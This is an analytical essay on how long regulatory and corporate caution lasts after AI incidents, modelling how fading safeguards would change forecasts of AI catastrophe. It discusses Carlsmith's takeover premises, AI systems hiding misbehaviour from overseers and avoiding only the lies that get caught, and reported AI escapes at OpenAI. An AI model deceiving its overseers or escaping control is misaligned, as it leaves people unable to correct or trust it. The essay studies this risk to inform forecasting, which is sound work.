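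That rate is a poor guide to how long rules adopted after an AI disaster would last. Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, and most people would not have noticed it, whereas the earlier rules followed explosions, crashes and a financial crisis. A larger disaster might produce laws with more public support, or hasty ones that are easier to attack. The record of the pauses also depends heavily on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish about themselves.

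OpenAI's new safeguards are also too recent to show much about how long they will last. They were still in place in December 2026, but less than five months had passed. Of the seventeen post-disaster requirements in the earlier table, only the chemical rule had weakened within five months. Almost any rule, including those that later disappeared, would be expected to survive that long.

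## What does weakening do to a forecast that counts on caution?

Forecasters of AI risk have to assume something about how long caution lasts, but the record is too short to settle it. Caution here means the extra safety effort, delay or regulation that a forecaster expects to follow once people have seen danger. The best-known forecasts treat it differently, and none explicitly includes caution that arrives after an incident and then wears off.

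### One probability for the whole period

In April 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) split the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
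|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% |
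| That outcome destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Caution affects Carlsmith's estimates for three of the six premises. Under the third, he expects regulation, liability and public backlash to make companies wary of using a doubtful system. He gives the fourth a 35 percent chance of being false partly because he expects plenty of "warning shots" first, meaning early failures in weaker systems that people notice and stop. Under the fifth, he thinks the world might still get the problem under control after $1 trillion of damage. He also says a serious incident could lead companies to recall products, legislatures to pass laws and governments to sign agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the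 United States.

Carlsmith doesn't think warnings will be enough by themselves, because people can recognise a problem without solving it. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that get caught. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows. And some developers will continue anyway, because they think the risk is small or the reward is large. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse in 2021. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, is more hopeful. He argues that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic and won't keep building systems that fail in alarming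 ways.

Carlsmith and Garfinkel mostly discuss whether the first response will be good enough. The histories in this account suggest that a response could also fail later, if people undo it after it has worked for some years. Carlsmith mentions in passing that people would need to stop a corrected problem from coming back. But he gives each premise a single probability for the whole period to 2070, which can't show that a safeguard was strong in 2035 and weak in 2045.

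His numbers limit how much this could matter. The probabilities of the first three premises multiply to about 21 percent. If caution were the only reason to doubt the fourth premise, and all of it faded, that premise would rise to 100 percent and the overall estimate to 7.9 percent. Removing all doubt about the fifth premise as well would give about 20 percent, roughly four times the original. Both cases are extreme, because he has other reasons for doubt, such as limits on what the systems can do. Raising the fourth premise to 75 percent and the fifth to 50, a milder change, gives 7.4 percent. That increase is noticeable but well within his own uncertainty, since his low and high guesses for the premises produced totals from about 1 to 40 percent.

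The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tried to map the main hypotheses in the debate about catastrophic AI risk and the links between them, using software that can assign a probability to each hypothesis. Its users could represent fading caution only by adding a separate hypothesis, such as "regulators will still be enforcing this rule in ten years". If a user enters only the chance that regulators respond to an incident, the rest of the calculation treats the response as permanent.

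### Caution that grows with wealth

Some economists expect caution to increase over time without any incident to prompt it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society whose technology makes it richer and also more likely to destroy itself. In their main example,

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, and x is the share of its possible consumption that the society allows itself. A society that gives up a tenth of its consumption for safety has x = 0.9. The exponents α and β set how strongly each one affects the risk.

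An ideal planner chooses x in every period. When the society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner accepts every risky technology and x stays at 1. As the society gets richer, another dollar of consumption matters less and there is a better future to lose, so the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety. Yearly risk therefore rises at first and falls later. In the simulation, which starts in about 1949, yearly risk is 0.1 percent today and begins to fall in about 25 years. The chance that civilisation survives indefinitely from today is about 65 percent.

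Caution can't fade with time in this model because the planner has no memory. The planner chooses x based on current technology and the value of the future, so caution doesn't require an accident. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) keep this mechanism in a later version and find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

Their equation is still useful for studying drift, in which a rule weakens without any change to its text. The simulation uses α = 1, β = 2 and technology that grows by 2 percent a year. If the society keeps x fixed, yearly risk grows by 2 percent a year and doubles in about 35 years, even though no rule has been repealed. To keep the risk steady, x would have to fall by 1 percent a year. In the long run the planner cuts x by 1.2 percent a year, which lowers the risk by only 0.4 percent a year.

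Rollbacks would do more damage to the long-run result. Civilisation can survive indefinitely in this model only if yearly risk keeps falling fast enough for the sum of the risks over all years to stay finite. If lobbying or elections kept yearly risk from ever dropping below some fixed level above zero, however low, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

In a comment quoted in a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman wrote that treating safety policy as something the whole world chooses together is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". By that logic, he pointed out, there would be no nuclear arsenals, and governments would have prepared well enough after earlier coronaviruses such as SARS to stop COVID-19. The SARS example is relevant here because the warning had not led to adequate protection by the time the next danger arrived.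 Trammell and Aschenbrenner do allow that sufficiently extreme policy failures can reverse their conclusion that faster growth is safer, but ordinary lobbying may not be extreme enough to do so.

### Forecasts that leave caution out

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities. The main inputs to its *AI Futures Model* (2025) are computing power, human labour, the automation of coding, and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and learning from experiments. An important milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff.

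In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project stated that its forecasts apply if progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government slowing it down. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this before, because its supporting material implied an adjustment for slowdowns while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The new wording is better, but readers who take the dates as predictions of what will happen are also assuming that no lasting caution will slow progress.

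A reader can roughly include caution by using a simplified version of the model from the same update, which starts from how much AI speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that coding with AI is currently twice as fast as coding without it. He guessed that the gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of about 20 times. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

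Suppose an incident leads governments or companies to cut the pace of progress by half (an invented figure). If the slowdown lasts, the milestone takes 42 months to arrive instead of 21. If the slowdown fades with a half-life of one year, the milestone arrives after about 28 months, a delay of only seven. Even for a milestone much further off, the delay would never exceed about nine months, because progress would have returned to nearly full speed.

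The same reasoning applies to the group's recommendation for avoiding disaster. AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026, days before the Hugging Face break-in. *AI 2040* describes a world in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

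If governments stopped all progress at once and the stop then faded smoothly, its half-life would have to be almost seven years to produce a ten-year delay in total. Half of the agency rules in the earlier sample had weakened within about five years, though usually only in part. Governments could renew the slowdown, so the plan might still succeed, but it needs political support to emerge and then last. One commenter on the announcement thought the politics was its weakest point, because it seemed to assume that American leaders would share the AI safety community's view by 2028.

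### A simple model of fading caution

None of these forecasts has a term for how quickly caution wears off, but adding one takes little mathematics. Let *h* be the yearly risk of a catastrophe without any caution. An incident happens, and people's response cuts that risk by a share *C*. The cut then fades at a rate *k*, so that *t* years later the yearly risk is

h × (1 − C × e^(−kt)).

Added up over *T* years, the total hazard is

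h × [T − C × (1 − e^(−kT)) / k]

and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−total hazard).

The inputs below are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger. Suppose *h* is 2 percent, *C* is 60 percent and caution has a half-life of five years. Then *k* is ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139. Over ten years, the fading caution has the same effect as 5.4 years of caution at full strength. The total hazard is 0.02 × (10 − 0.6 × 5.4), or about 0.135, and the risk is 12.6 percent. The table compares this with no caution and with permanent caution.

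| Caution after the incident | Risk over 2 years | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 18.1% | 45.1% |
| Fades, with a five-year half-life | 1.9% | 12.6% | 40.2% |
| Permanent | 1.6% | 7.7% | 21.3% |

Over ten years, a forecaster who assumes that caution is permanent would put the risk at 7.7 percent when it is really 12.6 percent, because fading removes nearly half of the protection. Over two years, fading removes only about 13 percent of the protection, and the two risk estimates are hard to tell apart. Over thirty years, it removes most of the protection, because caution that fades completely can provide only a limited total amount. Here the limit is 0.6 / 0.139, or the equivalent of about 4.3 years without any risk, however long the forecast runs.

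Fading matters a great deal for a forecast like Carlsmith's, which covers almost half a century, but much less for someone who expects a short dangerous period soon after the incident.

The choice of 2 percent has little effect on the share of protection lost as caution fades. Carlsmith's original 5 percent, spread evenly over the years to 2070, would be a risk of only about 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, the ten-year risk would be about 1 percent without caution, 0.7 percent with fading caution and 0.4 percent with permanent caution, so fading would still remove nearly half of the protection.

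The timing of the risk matters more. The example assumes the same danger every year, but many people who worry about AI expect it to grow as systems improve. Suppose the yearly risk climbs steadily from zero to 4 percent over the ten years, which gives the same total without caution. The five-year half-life then leaves 42 percent of the protection instead of 54, because caution is strongest in the early years, when the risk is lowest. The total risk is 13.9 percent.

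### How much caution, and how fast it fades

The model takes *C* as given, but a warning might produce much less caution than 60 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes the race to build human-level AI as a strategic game. In that game, a small disaster doesn't slow the players unless it changes what they stand to gain or lose. If each player values its own victory above a rival's, the warning speeds up the race, which would make *C* negative in the model above. The exception is a disaster bad enough to make governments impose liability for harm or rules for sharing the profits of success.

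This result assumes that players care only about their payoffs, and real companies have behaved differently, at least for short periods. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 without any new law. Still, if caution depends on a liability law, it could end abruptly when a legislature repeals the law, since the players' motives would be the same as before.

Past rules give more guidance on the fading rate than on any other input. Using the earlier rates of weakening for statutes (4.6 percent a year), agency rules (8.1 percent) and AI measures (47 percent) gives ten-year risks of 9.9, 11.1 and 16.0 percent. But using those rates directly is probably a mistake, because they measure the chance that a rule is weakened for the first time, and most weakenings removed only part of the rule. If an agency rule has an 8.1 percent chance of being cut each year and each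 cut removes a quarter of what is left, its protection fades by only about 2 percent a year, a half-life of about 34 years. The ten-year risk is then 8.7 percent, barely above the figure for permanent caution.

This is the strongest objection to worrying about fading, and the well control rule gives it some support, since most of the rule's provisions have survived. But those rates leave out non-enforcement, and nobody has measured how much it adds.

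### New incidents

An early incident is unlikely to be the last. Suppose further incidents happen at random, on average *m* times a year, and each one restores caution to its full strength. In the long run, average protection is then

m / (m + k)

of its peak. With the five-year half-life and one incident every five years on average, this is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.139), or 59 percent. One incident every two years would give 78 percent, and one every ten years 42 percent.

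Average protection is lower when incidents come at random than when they come at regular intervals. If an incident arrived exactly every five years, average protection would be 72 percent. Random timing leaves some very long gaps, and caution falls lowest during them.

The formula describes the long run. A forecast that begins just after an incident starts from full protection, so protection averages 71 percent over the first ten years and the risk is about 10.9 percent. Without new incidents the risk would be 12.6 percent, but the lower figure leaves out the harm those incidents do.

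Insurers use a similar model, the compound Poisson process, in which damaging events of random size arrive at random times. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of the most advanced AI, discusses it as a deliberately simple starting point. The model is easy to work with because past events don't affect when the next one comes. AI incidents probably don't behave that way, for at least two reasons. Strong caution should prevent some incidents, which removes the reminders that keep caution strong. And if Carlsmith is right that more capable systems will hide misbehaviour better, people will notice incidents less often. If the rate of noticed incidents fell from one every five years to one every twenty, long-run protection would drop from 59 to 27 percent, and people might take the quiet as a sign that they had solved the problem.

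It is also optimistic to assume that every incident fully restores caution. After the train derailment in East Palestine, more than three years passed without a new rail safety law.

### The part that stays, and changes of government

Some of what people do after a disaster is permanent for practical purposes. Nobody is going to rebuild double-hulled tankers with single hulls. If a share *f* of the original caution never fades, average protection in the long run with repeated incidents is

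f + (1 − f) × m / (m + k).

In the example, if no new incidents occur, the ten-year risk is 10.2 percent when half of the caution is permanent and 12.6 percent when all of it fades. Over thirty years the difference is larger, 31 percent versus 40 percent, because by then the permanent half provides nearly all the remaining protection. For a long forecast, the permanent share matters more than how fast the rest fades. It is also harder to estimate, because researchers have to wait decades to see how much caution remains.

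American agency rules changed mostly when a new president arrived, so smooth fading describes them poorly. If caution instead stays at full strength until an unsympathetic government takes over and halves it in one step, the ten-year risk is 12.5 percent when that happens one year after the incident and 9.3 percent when it happens after seven years.

A change of government also affects many safeguards at once. One administration can set out to weaken five separate rules, so they don't provide five independent chances that at least one survives. A later government can also restore rules, as when EPA brought back most of the chemical accident rule under the next president. Forecasters could account for this by estimating the outcome under two or three possible sequences of governments and averaging the results. That would reflect such changes better than a smooth curve, though it requires them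 to guess at elections.

### Thresholds that systems outgrow

Rules about AI often apply above a fixed threshold, such as the 10^26 training calculations in New York's RAISE Act. The threshold is a proxy for danger, and it is becoming less reliable. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, more than half of the progress comes from better software, which lets developers get the same ability from less computing. If, for illustration, software efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10^26 model with an eighth of the computing, and the Act would not cover the new model however dangerous it was.

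The 10^26 threshold will also cover more developers over time, as fixed thresholds in banking do. Cheaper computing will let more developers train models above it, including models that are unremarkable by then. The largest developers will probably stay above it for as long as they keep using more computing than everyone else. The gap in coverage would be among smaller developers who can match the dangerous abilities of earlier models while staying below the threshold.

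In the simple model, drift, the decline in the share of the risk that a rule covers, adds to the fading rate. If that share shrinks as fast as politicians weaken the rule, the half-life falls from five years to two and a half, and the ten-year risk rises from 12.6 to 14.7 percent. Unlike repeal, drift can happen without lobbying or an election. For AI, it could also be faster than repeal, because software changes far more quickly than oil wells or bank accounts.

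AI companies' safety policies mostly avoid this version of the problem. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they set capability thresholds, assign safeguards to each and test the model. A capability threshold still applies if a model reaches it with less computing power. But the safeguards can go out of date, since this year's agents may get past a barrier that held last year's. OpenAI found in September 2026 that the upgrades it had made since July were not enough.

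The tests can go out of date as well. Many forecasts rest on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that each longer set of tasks costs far more to build, and he worried that METR would basically have given up measuring by 2027. If the tests can't measure the strongest models, neither companies nor regulators can show whether those models are above or below a threshold.

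Preventing drift requires someone whose job is to keep revising the rule. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and Raman, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that progress depends partly on institutions that can maintain and update models of AI risk over time. That is sensible, but officials can also use the power to revise a rule to loosen it, as the Fed did in 2019 when it put most banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets in its lightest category for large banks.

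### Whether caution about AI would fade like earlier rules

Caution about AI could fade faster than the rules on banks and drilling, mainly because of competition. A rule on drilling in the Gulf of Mexico binds every company that drills there, but a rule on AI in one country doesn't bind developers elsewhere, so companies can always argue that it helps their foreign rivals. In one scenario in the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the economy grows strongly while a race makes safety less of a priority. Competition was also part of the reason Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause.

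The temptation to loosen AI rules should also grow over time, because an unrestricted AI system becomes more valuable as it improves, whereas removing a blowout preventer saves roughly the same amount each year. Carlsmith argues that once a system could plausibly help with pandemics, cancer or military rivalry, people who suspect it is unsafe may still decide to use it. Monitoring costs also recur, and past rules with recurring costs tended to lose more protection.

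There are also reasons to expect caution about AI to last longer. Two serious escapes at OpenAI came within about ten weeks of each other, whereas offshore drilling has not had another accident like Deepwater Horizon in sixteen years. If incidents stay that frequent and visible, caution will have little time to fade between them. Coffee's theory of retreat also depends on the danger receding from view, and the dangers of AI may stay in the news because the systems keep getting stronger. Some changes are also built into how companies work. A company that has learned to train its models without internet access has less reason to go back, though removing that restriction would take very little work, unlike removing a tanker's second hull.

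Faster fading seems more likely than slower fading. The reasons to expect slower fading depend mostly on incidents that keep happening and that people keep noticing, without any of them being the catastrophe itself. The reasons to expect faster fading, competition and recurring costs, don't depend on such incidents. But the comparison rests on cases that differ from AI in almost every respect, and a forecaster would be justified in trying half-lives from about two years to thirty. In the ten-year example, that range gives a risk of 9 to 15 percent.

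The first year without an incident that makes the news will be a better guide than any of these arguments. If OpenAI is still using roughly a fifth more computing for monitoring at the end of that year, slow fading will look more plausible.
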